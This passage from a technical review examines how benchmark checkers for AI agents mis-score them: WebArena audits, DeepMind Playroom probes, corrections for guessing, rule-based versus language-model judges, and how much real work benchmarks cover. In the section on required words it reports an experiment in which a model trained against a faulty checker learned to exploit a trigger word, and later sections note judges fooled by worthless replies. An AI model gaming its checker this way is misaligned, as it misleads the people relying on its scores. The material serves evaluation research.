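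The counts for WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of shopping sites, forums and similar services, can be worked out from the published percentages. The experts found 119 successes in 310 test runs. The checkers passed 64 of those and 17 of the 191 failures, so *r* was 0.46 and *a* was 0.09. These errors lowered the measured success rate from 38 to 26 per cent and reversed the order of two agents. The experts judged that the agent based on GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3 per cent of its runs and the one based on Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3 per cent, while the checkers put the rates at 25.6 and 29.5 per cent. Each agent had 78 runs, so the gap in the checkers' results is only three runs and could easily be chance.

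How well a checker works depends on the task. WorkArena's checkers look up records and fields in business software, which leaves less room for interpretation. They passed 34 of the 37 runs that the experts approved and none that the experts rejected. But on WorkArena++, which uses the same software for longer, multi-step tasks, the checkers passed only 20 of 52 successful runs.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) used two language models and two groups of human reviewers to re-examine 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. They judged 15.3 per cent of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7 per cent of the runs the checker had rejected a success, and in another 4.7 per cent the task itself was broken. For WebArena, the checkers had wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs, or 22 per cent. These figures seem much milder than *r* because they are shares of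 recorded failures, whereas *r* is the share of successes that the checker rejected. As a share of recorded failures, the WebArena counts from Lù and colleagues give 55 wrong verdicts out of 229, or 24 per cent, so the two papers' results agree. The results aren't independent, however, because 93 of the 150 runs come from *AgentRewardBench*.

The problem persists with a newer model. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, tested GPT-5.5 in four set-ups on a 165-task version of WebArena and had people review every run that the checker marked as failed. The checker had rejected between 15.5 and 24.6 per cent of the runs that counted as successes after the review, depending on the set-up. This variation distorted at least one comparison. With one set-up, raising the limit from 15 actions to 25 appeared to reduce the agent's successes from 49 to 43,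 but after the review the drop was only from 58 to 57. The higher limit had barely affected the agent's performance, but more of its successful runs had ended in a form that the checker didn't recognise.

Neither of these audits could find false accepts, because their reviewers looked only at failures. *Veritas* (2026) searched for errors in both directions. An AI agent did part of the work, reading the checkers' code and writing candidate answers to expose suspected faults. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult agent tasks, 27 of the 82 checkers accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. One of them scored a list of genes without penalizing wrong entries. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution after the auditors removed one block of its changes. Across all the benchmarks in the audit, the checkers were too lenient more often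 than too strict. These counts show that a wrong answer can pass, but not how often agents submit one, so they can't be used as values for *a*.

### Grading, several thresholds and calibration

A graded score avoids the sudden jump from zero to one. The Position probe could, for instance, give full credit up to 0.5 metres, none beyond 2 metres and credit that falls steadily in between. A ball at 1.01 metres would then score almost the same as one at 0.99. But an agent that always leaves the ball at 1.25 metres would have the same average score, 0.5, as one that places it perfectly half the time and does nothing the other half. Someone choosing between these agents couldn't tell them apart from the average alone.

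For longer tasks, Gan and colleagues measure progress as the share of subgoals that reviewers can verify after each action. With *m* subgoals, and *z* equal to one for a verified subgoal and zero otherwise, progress after action *t* is

P(t) = (1/m) Σₖ zₖ(t).

This number can fall as well as rise, so unlike a rule that accepts success at any time step, it shows when an agent reaches a correct state and then spoils it. It also helps show where a failed run went wrong. But each subgoal still needs its own definition of success, and the choice to weight them all equally also affects the score.

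Reporting success at several thresholds takes very little extra work in the Playroom. The engine tracks every object's position, so the same 1,000 episodes can give success rates at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres, provided the episode doesn't end when the ball first comes within 1 metre. If one agent leads at every distance, the ranking doesn't depend on the threshold. If one agent leads at 1 metre and another at 1.5, they probably differ in how closely they place things, which a single score would have hidden. An agent that carries the ball right past the bed would still pass at every distance, so Position also needs to check that the agent has let go of the ball and that the ball has stayed put. Software tests rarely have a number that can be varied in this way. For web tasks, Gan and colleagues recommend publishing both the checker's score and the human-corrected score.

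None of this tells the author what people mean by "near". For that, people have to judge a sample of episodes, including both passes and failures, so that the researchers can calibrate the checker. They can move the threshold to the distance where the checker and the raters disagree least, and do so separately for each kind of object if the raters treat a mug differently from a bed. This would also answer DeepMind's question about lifting. Alternatively, they can keep the threshold, estimate the error rates and correct the score:

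s = (observed score − a) / (1 − r − a).

For the invented agents A and B, this correction recovers the true rates of 0.80 and 0.70. It works only if each agent has its own estimate of *r*, because a shared estimate would leave A and B in the wrong order.

Raters make mistakes too. On a set of reference episodes with known answers, DeepMind's annotators reached almost 90 per cent balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures. Rater error alone could therefore produce a measured *r* of a few percentage points, but 0.46 is much too large to explain this way.

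Calibration also requires some of the human labour that probes were supposed to save. If *r* is around 0.3, estimating it with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 84 true successes. An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time produces that many in about 105 episodes, which a rater can watch in at most three and a half hours. Calibrating all six probes therefore takes up to 21 hours per agent, compared with roughly 183 hours of play for an interactive evaluation.

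## Scoring answers given in language

The Colour, Exist and Count probes compare the agent's words with words that the author has approved, instead of using a distance threshold. The author therefore has to decide in advance which answers to accept.

### How the question probes score a reply

In all three probes, only the agent's first utterance counts, because it ends the episode. The checker looks up that utterance in a closed answer set, a complete list of the right answers for that episode.

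Ending the episode at the first utterance stops an agent from passing by listing every possible answer. Without this rule, an agent that counted aloud from zero to five would pass every Count episode. But the rule also prevents an agent from correcting itself.

A closed set of answers suits the Exist probe, which has only two. Colours are harder to list. The vocabulary in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* has about 550 words, including aqua, cyan, teal, turquoise, lavender, violet and purple, and someone has to decide which of them are correct for a particular toy. For a related measure, the researchers automatically checked whether the coloured objects that setters mentioned were in the room. People scored 0.87, which the researchers attributed to colour words missing from their dictionary of acceptable answers. The same gap may help explain why people scored 0.73 on the Colour probe,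 their lowest result on the three question probes.

Human judges don't fully agree about colours either. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reviews 100 human attempts at recorded scenarios that raters had marked as failures. In 15 of them, the problem was an ambiguous answer. The usual disputes were over colours, especially shades of pink or off-white, and over the number of objects, since some are out of sight until the player explores the room.

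The wording of a reply can also affect its score. Human solvers in the Playroom typed 26,023 different utterances, averaging about four words. Under the published rule for Colour, taken literally, "it is a red ball" fails unless that sentence is on the list of accepted answers, although the code may strip the extra words first.

### A question with no list of answers

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* gives "what are you looking at right now" as an example of a question that is particularly hard to score with a program. The question is ordinary in this setting, since one of the prompts given to human setters was to ask what the other player was looking at or noticing.

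The right answer changes whenever the agent turns its head, but the game engine could work out which objects are in view. The number of good replies is a harder problem. Suppose eight objects are visible and each has three natural descriptions, such as "a ball", "a red ball" and "a small red ball". The agent can leave each object out or describe it in one of three ways, which gives 4⁸ − 1 = 65,535 non-empty replies before any variation in order or grammar. It could also truthfully say "the corner of the room" or "you".

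An author could replace the list with a rule that accepts any reply naming a visible object. This rule would pass an agent that always said "a wall", even if the agent couldn't see. A person would find that answer odd after hearing it a few times, but a rule that scores each episode separately can't detect the repetition.

Many other questions have the same difficulty. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) lists the instructions for 162 recorded scenarios from sessions where people were trying to challenge the agent. By a count of that list, 41 are questions, and 24 of those ask for a number, a colour, a comparison or a yes or no, so a closed set of correct answers is at least possible. The other 17 ask where something is, for the names of objects, or what the agent is noticing. "Where is the pink ball?"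 could be answered with "on the shelf", "behind you" or "in the bedroom", and all three could be true at once.

### Clarifying questions

Abramson and colleagues also had people watch recorded episodes and mark moments of progress or error, as training data for a reward model. In conversations, the raters had to mark any correct and relevant utterance as positive. In one example from their instructions, the setter asks for the ball to be put in the box and the solver replies, "The white or the red one?" This reply should be marked positive because it is a relevant question.

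A question probe would fail an agent that asks for clarification. If the room contains a large ball and a small one, and the agent answers "What colour is the ball?" with "The big one or the small one?", the episode ends with a score of zero because the reply isn't a colour. An agent that guesses which ball was meant might pass, so guessing scores better on average than asking.

In another of the raters' examples, the solver corrects itself. The setter asks whether there is a purple rocket in the room, and there is. The solver says "No" and then "Yes". The raters mark the first answer as negative and the second as positive, whereas Exist would stop after "No".

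In the Position probe, the agent can ask about the white or the red ball without ending the episode, but the script can't reply, so asking only loses time. In recorded scenarios, the setter likewise does nothing after the agent takes over, so human raters can judge whether a clarifying question was sensible but can't see what the agent would have done with the answer. Some raters also failed players for typing unnecessary text in the chat.

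A probe for clarifying questions would need a scripted second turn. The script could place two balls of different colours in the room, secretly choose one, ask the agent to fetch "the ball", and answer one question about its colour. The checker would then test whether the agent brings the chosen ball. The probe would also need episodes with only one ball, to detect agents that ask every time.

### How much of the score is guessing

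A correct guess isn't a false accept, because the answer is right. The score misleads only when someone takes it as evidence that the agent looked. To find out how well an agent could score by guessing, the DeepMind researchers used behavioural cloning to train a blind agent, which received the questions but no images.

On Exist, the blind agent scored 0.56. BGR·A, which the researchers rated best on most of their evaluations, scored 0.72. The usual correction for guessing assumes that an agent knows the answer in a share *k* of episodes and guesses in the rest, with a chance *g* of being right. Its score is then

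p = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (p − g)/(1 − g).

When yes and no are equally common, *g* is 0.5. The blind agent's score becomes 0.12, BGR·A's becomes 0.44, and people's drops from 0.80 to 0.60. The correction also doubles the standard error, from about 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points for BGR·A over 1,000 episodes.

The blind agent can't have known the answer in 12 per cent of episodes by looking. Over 1,000 episodes, 0.56 is nearly four standard errors above 0.5, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The generator made yes and no only approximately equal overall, and the balance may have differed from object to object, in which case an agent could gain a little by learning which objects are usually present. A better value for *g* is therefore the blind agent's own score:

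| Probe | Blind agent | BGR·A | People | BGR·A, corrected | People, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Exist | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Count | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

Colour changes least, because an agent has little chance of naming the right colour without seeing the object. On Count, BGR·A did no better than the blind agent, so its score is no evidence that it could count. The score doesn't show whether BGR·A guessed, saw some of the objects and miscounted them, or answered before looking around the corner of the L-shaped room.

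Count has six possible answers, but zero, one and two were the most frequent, so an agent could score above one in six without looking at anything. Without the blind agent, a reader might have set *g* at one in six, calculated a corrected score of 0.14 for BGR·A, and taken it for a weak ability to count. Suppose the answers from zero to five are right in 30, 28, 22, 10, 6 and 4 per cent of episodes. An agent that always says "zero" scores 0.30. One that guesses each number as often as it occurs scores the sum of the squared frequencies, about 0.23, which is seven points lower.

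Authors should therefore report how often each answer is correct and how a blind agent scored. Readers can work out from the frequencies what the best constant answer would earn. The blind agent's score can also reflect cues in the questions, which the frequencies don't show. It also helps to report accuracy separately for each true answer. An agent that always says "one" is right whenever the true answer is "one" and wrong otherwise, so its accuracy averaged over the six answers is one in six, however common "one" is.

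The control should also resemble the agent it is compared with. The blind agent was trained by plain behavioural cloning. The sighted agent trained the same way scored 0.18 on Colour, 0.59 on Exist and 0.27 on Count, within four points of the blind agent on every probe. For this kind of agent, sight added almost nothing that the probes could measure. BGR·A had additional training, and a blind version of it might have guessed better than the blind agent in the table.

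Scores can still mislead when human raters replace the script. In the recorded scenarios, an agent without vision did reasonably well on questions even though people marked its answers, but it failed almost completely at following instructions. The researchers suggested that it exploited common answers and questions with few possible replies. They left a statistic that penalises guessing to future work.

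### Exact match

Most of the recent measurements of answer checkers come from mathematics, where language models are trained with a reward for each correct answer. The exact error rates don't apply to agents in a room or on a website, but checkers for those agents must also decide whether two expressions mean the same thing.

An exact-match checker passes the agent if its answer is identical to a reference answer, usually ignoring differences such as capital letters. More elaborate rules also recognise equivalent formulas. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three such rule-based checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. More than 99 per cent of the answers the checkers passed were correct, but they recognised only 86 per cent of the correct answers on average, and 78 per cent on one difficult dataset. In the terms used for thresholds,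 false accepts were rare and *r* was about 0.14. Typical correct answers that such rules miss are 0.5π for 90° and "180 minutes" for "3 hours".

*TinyV* (2025) identifies natural language in either the model's response or the reference answer as the main cause of false rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that 38.5 per cent of the 226,000 rejected responses in that work were correct. This figure is a share of rejections, so it is not a value for *r*. The Maine example from the web benchmarks, in which a full sentence naming Acadia National Park was rejected, is the same kind of error.

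Huang and colleagues also found that the rules recognised a smaller share of stronger models' correct answers. They attribute this to difficult questions that only those models can solve and whose answers are harder for the rules to match. The extra misses raise *r* for stronger agents and narrow their measured lead.

### Required words

A looser rule checks only whether the reply contains a required word or phrase. It would accept the full sentence about Acadia, but also "anywhere but Acadia National Park" or a list of every national park in the country.

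The simplest version of the rule, which looks for the required letters anywhere in the answer, would be almost useless for the Playroom's questions. "None" contains "one", so an agent that says there are none passes when the answer is one. "Colored" contains "red", so "a blue colored ball" passes when the answer is red. "I don't know" contains "no", so it would pass in the half of Exist episodes where the answer is "no". Matching whole words fixes these cases, but "yes or no" still contains both answers and always passes. The rule also rejects "4" when the required word is "four", and "turquoise" when it is "blue".

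Authors can add forbidden words, such as every number except the right one. This stops the agent from passing by listing answers, but it also rejects correct replies like "three, two of them on the table". Each repair handles only the replies the author thought of.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a keyword earned credit during training. The researchers planted a fault in the checker for some arithmetic tasks so that the word "python" made it accept wrong answers. The trained model's true success rate was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent when the checker worked properly. With a second fault, triggered by the opening word "Certainly", the rate was 64.3 per cent. The model did not exploit a fault that worked only half the time. DeepMind's agents never trained on probe scores, so they couldn't have learned such a word this way, but a model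 trained against similar checkers elsewhere might have.

### Structured answers

The task author can instead require the answer in a fixed form, such as a number in a marked box, a date in a named field or one option from a menu. A program then extracts the value and compares it with the reference answer using the rules for that type of value, so it doesn't have to interpret a sentence. The agent can explain its answer elsewhere without affecting the score.

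Extracting the answer from a response also causes errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, changing the extraction method alone can shift scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH by up to 10 percentage points. They also cite an audit that rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on about half of them. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle. Benchmarks that don't publish their checker configuration are therefore hard to compare, because the configuration can change the score more than a better model would.

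False accepts are less common, but the audit found a checker that accepted numbers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. This tolerance makes sense for a measured length, but not for a count of files or an account number. A menu also shows the agent which answers are possible. With four equally likely options, an agent that knows nothing scores 0.25 on average by guessing, so the author again has to correct for it.

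Requiring answers in a set format also tests whether the agent can follow that format. An agent that finds the right date but puts it in the wrong field scores zero. This is reasonable for an agent that fills in expense claims, because using the right field is part of the job. In a test of whether an agent can see colours, it would be better to record invalid replies separately from wrong ones, so that readers can tell which kind of failure lowered the score.

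### A language model as judge

A language-model judge receives the question, the agent's reply, usually a reference answer, and instructions for comparing the two. It can accept "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours", even if nobody has written a rule for converting units. Its typical error is accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report a test by Cai and colleagues on 500 mathematics problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones.

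This tendency isn't universal. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics reward model that accepted just 2 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of correct ones. However, the tendency also appears when judges score open-ended work against a rubric, a list of criteria. A weak judge of medical answers wrongly credited 10.3 per cent of failed criteria and wrongly denied 6.8 per cent of satisfied ones. For science, the figures were 19.8 and 4.4 per cent.

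Some judge models accept replies that contain no answer. Huang and colleagues paired 471 mathematics problems with 13 kinds of worthless reply, including empty symbols such as an opening bracket, gibberish, and phrases claiming that the answer is correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 29.7 per cent of the empty symbols, and a smaller model in the same family accepted 44.4 per cent. Qwen2.5-72B, a large general-purpose model, accepted 0.4 per cent. Size alone did not prevent these errors, since the 72-billion-parameter mathematical version accepted 18.9 per cent.

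Two small models trained to check answers, general-verifier and xVerify-3B, were about equally precise on ordinary replies. When either accepted an answer that the rules had rejected, it was right 90 per cent of the time. But general-verifier accepted 22.1 per cent of replies that opened with a misleading phrase, while xVerify-3B accepted 0.2 per cent, a difference that a test on ordinary answers alone would have missed. Huang and colleagues suggest that general-verifier is easier to mislead because it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the reply can steer that reasoning, whereas xVerify gives its verdict directly.

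Error rates also depend heavily on how the judge is used. Gupta and Joshi report a study by Zhao and colleagues in which single symbols and generic openings to a line of reasoning fooled Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 per cent of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6 per cent and OpenAI's o1 6 per cent. The Qwen2.5-72B rate is far above anything Huang and colleagues measured. The two groups used different worthless replies and probably different instructions to the judge, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model. All of these judges are old by late-2026 standards. Newer ones may be much harder to fool, but a benchmark's author would have to test the judge with the benchmark's own prompt to find out.

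Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The survey also reports that nine frontier models together carried about as much information as two independent votes. Giving the judge a reference answer matters more. Without a reference, one judge rejected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were more convincing.

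### When a judge is worth its errors

A model judge adds almost nothing when the answers come from a closed set. The Exist task, for example, needs only a rule that recognises yes and no. The case for a judge is stronger when correct answers can take many forms. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared a rule-based checker with 13 model-based ones on 168 cases, and concluded that a strong model-based checker becomes highly important when the training data is harder to verify.

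Using both rules and a model is often better than using either alone. In the hybrid system that Huang and colleagues tested, the rules judge every answer first and the model sees only those that the rules reject. The share of correct answers recognised rose by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98 per cent of the answers passed were still correct. A poor model can't reject answers that the rules have accepted, but it can still accept wrong answers that the rules rejected.

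Whether the second step reduces the total number of errors depends on the agent. Let *s* be the agent's true success rate and *r* the share of right answers that the rules reject. Let *u* be the share of those rejected answers that the judge recovers, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it lets through. The judge removes more errors than it adds when

s × r × u > (1 − s) × b.

In the mathematics tests *r* was 0.14, and the better judges achieved a *u* of roughly 0.8. With these values, if the agent succeeds half the time, the judge is worth using as long as it accepts fewer than about 11 per cent of wrong answers. If the agent succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, the limit falls to 0.6 per cent, because there are few right answers to recover and many wrong ones that the judge could accept. For the WebArena checkers examined by experts, *r* was 0.46 and the true success rate was 38 per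 cent, so with the same *u* a judge could accept up to 23 per cent of wrong answers and still reduce the total number of errors. A judge can therefore make scores more accurate for strong agents and less accurate for weak ones on the same benchmark.

The formula weights both errors equally. An author who expects agents to be trained against the checker should set a stricter limit on *b*, because an agent can learn to repeat a worthless reply that passes.

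### Measuring agreement with people

The simplest measure is how often the judge and a person give the same verdict. It is misleading when most attempts have the same outcome. If an agent fails 90 per cent of the time, a judge that fails everything agrees with a careful person in 90 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same way as the formula for guessing:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

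Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater passes an answer. For the judge that fails everything, both are 0.9, so kappa is zero. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with two human annotators on 1,000 ordinary answers and obtained a kappa of 0.93, which is close to perfect agreement. But the same model accepted 14.6 per cent of the symbols and stock phrases in Zhao's study, so a high kappa on ordinary answers doesn't show that a judge will reject an empty one.

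Kappa also combines the two kinds of error, so it can't be used in the formula above. Authors should publish the false accept and false reject rates separately, measured on a sample that includes both answers the judge passed and answers it failed. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the outputs of the model under test and reporting them with the checker's version and configuration, the rate of invalid responses, and the results of deliberate attempts to fool the checker. As with thresholds, each agent needs its own rates, because one may answer in full sentences and another in single words.

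Confirming a small false accept rate takes a large sample. If a judge accepts none of 300 wrong answers, its true rate could still be about 1 per cent (the upper 95 per cent limit is roughly three divided by the number of answers). Showing that the rate is below 0.6 per cent, as the weak agent in the example requires, takes about 500 wrong answers with none accepted. The author can produce these easily from right answers to other questions, empty strings and stock phrases, and people need to check only that none of them happens to be correct. Human verdicts on real answers take more work. At least two people should judge some of the same answers, because a judge can't be expected to agree with people about an answer like "off-white" more often than they agree with each other.

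With such a judge, "What are you looking at right now?" could be used as a probe after all. The engine would list the objects in view, and the judge would decide whether the reply fits the list. A blind agent would still have to take the test for comparison, because "a wall" fits almost every list and an agent could give that answer without seeing anything.

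## How much of natural interaction the probes cover

A reliable judge of free answers would let researchers write more question probes, but people in the Playroom asked for much more than answers. The six templates can produce only about 900 different sentences from the Playroom's 23 kinds of small object and 10 kinds of furniture. Most of these (736) come from Position, which can pair each small object with any of 32 other things. Human setters in the same environment typed 320,144 different utterances. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* reports 778,808 different instructions for the larger Playhouse. At about four instructions per episode, setters gave roughly 1.2 million in total, or about 63 different wordings for every 100 instructions.

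*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* counts each different utterance as a different task, which overcounts the tasks. "Lift boat" and "lift the boat" are two utterances, but one checker could score both. Sorting the requests by what the solver has to do is a more useful way to see what the probes miss.

### Sorting what people asked for

The appendix to *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists 25 kinds of request that DeepMind prompted setters to make, 15 for actions and 10 for questions. About six match a probe: lifting something, going somewhere, positioning one thing relative to another, counting, naming a colour, and saying whether something exists. The match for Position is only partial, because setters could choose any spatial relation and the probe tests "near". No probe tests handing an object over, pushing one object with another,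 or comparing sizes.

The same appendix prints the human instructions from the recorded scenarios. Five of the first twenty fit a template, if one ignores how they describe the object. Two of these ask the solver to lift something, and the other three ask it to go to the dining table, count bananas and give the colour of a chest. A sixth, to put the train engine on the wardrobe, resembles Position but needs a stricter check, because the Position checker would also pass an engine left on the floor beside the wardrobe. Of the other fourteen, three ask for towers, five for rows or triangles, two for objects to be put into a bin and two for deliveries to the setter. One of the remaining two asks for a comparison of sizes, and the other asks what the agent is noticing.

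The whole list runs from 0 to 162, so it has 163 lines, although the paper gives the number of scenarios as 162. It can be sorted as follows:

| Request | Instructions | Matching probe |
|---|---|---|
| Count something | 10 | Count |
| Lift something | 7 | Lift |
| Give the colour of something | 6 | Colour |
| Say whether something is there | 4 | Exist |
| Go to something | 2 | Go |
| Put something next to something else | 1 | Position |
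| Build a row, tower or other shape | 38 | None |
| Put something on, in or under something else | 25 | None |
| Bring or hand something over | 17 | None |
| Say where something is, name objects, or say what the agent notices | 17 | None |
| Touch, push or hit one object with another | 15 | None |
| Compare sizes or colours | 4 | None |
| Other actions, including two-step instructions | 17 | None |

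The counts come from reading the instructions one by one, since DeepMind did not sort the list this way. Another reader might put a few in different rows. For example, the Exist row includes a question about whether there are five green objects in the bedroom, which is partly a counting task.

By this count, the templates fit 30 of the 163 instructions, or 18 per cent. They fit 20 of the 41 questions but only 10 of the 122 requests for action. The Position probe tests whether one object is next to another, which these setters asked for in only one instruction. In 25 instructions, they asked for an object on, in or under another.

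The people who gave these instructions were trying to challenge the agent, so they probably avoided easy requests such as lifting a ball. The list is therefore not a random sample of ordinary play, and the templates may fit ordinary sessions better. As a rough comparison, six of the 25 prompts match a probe, and these would have accounted for 24 per cent of requests if setters had seen every prompt equally often.

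### What new templates would and would not fix

Missing skills are the easiest gap to close. Once somebody has defined a row, a probe for rows would apply to 18 of the 38 requests for shapes. Each new probe takes time to write, but it gives a working test of something the old probes left out. For towers, Abramson and colleagues relied on people instead. They collected 55,000 episodes in which setters asked for towers, often of particular objects or in particular places, and human raters marked the agent's progress.

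The wording of instructions is harder to cover. The setter identifies the object by a plain name, sometimes with a room, in only 11 of the 30 instructions that fit a template. The others describe it by its colour, shape, use or position. One setter wrote, "Lift the red color object which flies in the air in bedroom". The game engine stores the object's type, but a checker also needs a list of which toys represent things that fly. In another instruction, the setter asks for the ball "which is not used for the tennis", so the checker has to handle a negation and possibly accept more than one ball.

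Some variation is easy to add. An author could collect fifty ways people ask for a boat to be lifted, including misspellings, and use the same checker for all of them. RoboPlayground already stores a set of paraphrases with each task. One checker is enough when the sentences refer to the same object and ask for the same result. An ambiguous sentence, such as the Playroom request that could have meant either the aeroplane or the keyboard, needs a checker that accepts every reasonable reading.

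Adding more templates doesn't help probes cover dialogue, because a script that speaks once can't respond to the agent. In the Playhouse, setters watched the solver and decided when to give the next instruction. Some requests also need a second player in the room, such as "Stand far from me" or handing over a teddy bear. Even DeepMind's 2020 evaluation, in which people judged recorded agents, replayed the setter's actions from old episodes, so it left out the prompts for handing something over and for doing two things in succession. A probe for these interactions needs a program that plays the other person.

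A plain average of the six probe scores also ignores how often people make each kind of request. It gives Position the same weight as Count, although the list contains one Position request and ten Count requests. Researchers could weight the probe scores by how often each kind of request appears in the recorded data, as DeepMind did for its human evaluations. This barely changes the result for the best 2020 agent, which averages 0.57 on the six probes without weighting and 0.55 when weighted by the frequencies in the table.

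The requests with no probe matter much more, since their weight in the average is zero. If probes cover a share *c* of requests, an agent's overall success rate is

S = cS₁ + (1 − c)S₀,

where S₁ is its success on the covered requests and S₀ its success on the rest. With *c* at 0.18 and S₁ at 0.55, S could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if the agent fails everything else, to 92 per cent, if it succeeds at everything else. This is only an illustration, because the 2020 agent never faced these instructions. In practice an agent that lifts things well will probably also build better rows, but the size of that benefit has to come from other evidence.

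Combining prompts with modifiers greatly increases the number of probes needed. DeepMind's prompts came with ten modifiers, which told the setter, for example, to refer to objects by colour or to use words such as "not" and "isn't". With 25 prompts, there are 250 pairs, and combining those pairs into two-step instructions would give 62,500. Probe writers can reuse some code, since a function that finds "the red one" works for both lifting and going, but they still have to check that the combined code scores episodes correctly. "Lift the drum and place on the blue pillow" looks like Lift followed by Position, but the Lift rule ends the episode when the agent picks up the drum, before it can place it. Running 250 probes for 1,000 episodes each would take up to 8,300 hours of simulated time, compared with 175 for the original six.

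The 2021 paper raises the same problem for data collection. Its researchers considered having people follow templated scripts, but decided that nobody could know in advance which scripts would cover natural behaviour. They included free-form instructions as well as prompts. In one case, the setter asked the solver to use any object to knock a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled near the clock. A checker for that task would have to determine what hit the ball and where it stopped, and whoever wrote it might never use it again.

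### The case for narrow probes

Natural instructions are a poor way to find out which skill an agent lacks. An agent asked to lift the object at the top right of the rack in the living room, for example, has to find the room, recognise the rack, work out which object the setter means, reach it and grab it. If it managed each of the five steps 80 per cent of the time, independently, it would complete the task only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵), and the overall score wouldn't show which step to improve. A failure on a simpler instruction such as "Lift a ball" has fewer possible causes.

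Natural samples can also contain too few examples of a skill. At the rate in DeepMind's list, it would take about 163,000 human instructions to find 1,000 that ask for one object next to another, whereas a probe generates 1,000 in a single run. This is partly why the group didn't rely on free play for its training data either. It expected people to fall into a few habits and take simple abilities, such as recognising objects, for granted.

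A narrow probe can also test one specific idea about what an agent has learned. In the orange-duck experiment, an agent that had learned each combination of colour and object as a single item should have failed both to lift an orange duck and to name its colour. The agent's scores barely dropped, which suggests that it had learned "orange" and "duck" separately and could combine them.

The researchers wrote that they had every reason to expect the same for other compound concepts. Their evidence was one randomly chosen combination of object and colour, and two kinds of request. The result doesn't cover combinations of verbs or spatial relations, which make up much of what the probes miss.

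Later tests showed a limit to this ability. The 2021 paper reports that a Playhouse agent couldn't follow the command to "clear" a surface, which was absent from its training data, until it had trained on demonstrations. About one hour of demonstrations brought it close to its best performance. For a new object, a drum, under 12 hours of human play was enough for the agent to reach its best performance at lifting it and naming its colour.

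The ordinary Position probe also helped to show how skills transfer. The researchers separated the instructions containing "put", "position" or "place" and trained agents on different amounts of them. An agent trained on an eighth of these instructions plus all the other data reached 60 per cent of the performance of one trained on everything, compared with 7 per cent for an agent trained on that eighth alone. Training on other tasks had therefore helped with positioning, and a test that mixed all the tasks together couldn't have isolated the effect.

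### Benchmarks and real work

Current agent benchmarks contain far more tasks than the Playroom had probes, and researchers have started to measure their coverage. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. They used O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. A language model assigned each of 10,288 sampled tasks to the fields of work and the skills it involved. Two people checked 90 of the assignments and agreed with the model about 90 per cent of the time.

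The benchmarks covered 13 of 23 job families (56.5 per cent) and 35 of 41 kinds of activity (85.4 per cent). But a category counted as covered if it had even one task, and most tasks fell into a few categories. The largest group was in computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6 per cent of US workers. Management made up 1.4 per cent of the assigned examples and legal work 0.3 per cent, although 88 per cent of management work and 70 per cent of legal work is digital. Hardly any tasks involved interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs.

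Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to convenience, because benchmark authors favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results easy to verify. They infer this from which fields the tasks come from and did not ask the benchmark authors. The same selection limited the probes to "very canonical interactions". Adding tasks of the same kind doesn't widen coverage. SWE-bench has 2,294 programming tasks and covers 13.0 per cent of the fields, while GDPval has 220 tasks from many occupations and covers 47.8 per cent.

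*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a lower figure for activities. It maps 452 public benchmarks onto the same 41 O*NET activities and finds that they cover only 24. The other 17 are physical and managerial. The two results differ partly because this mapping assigns whole benchmarks, including many that don't involve agents, while the other assigns individual tasks. Some of the matches are also loose. For example, the 21 benchmarks matched to "Assisting and Caring for Others" include versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which can measure what a model knows about care but not its ability to provide it.

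A few tasks can arguably cover a lot of work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) starts from 287 computer-related occupations, identifies the skills they share, such as data analysis and writing, and builds tasks for each skill. It calculates that the tasks cover 70.1 to 95.2 per cent of employment, depending on the skill. This is a reasonable way to choose a small set of tests, but these percentages measure how many people's jobs involve a skill, not how much of each job an agent could do. By the same standard, Lift would cover most requests for action in the Playhouse, because a solver has to pick things up to build a row, fill a bin or bring somebody a pillow.

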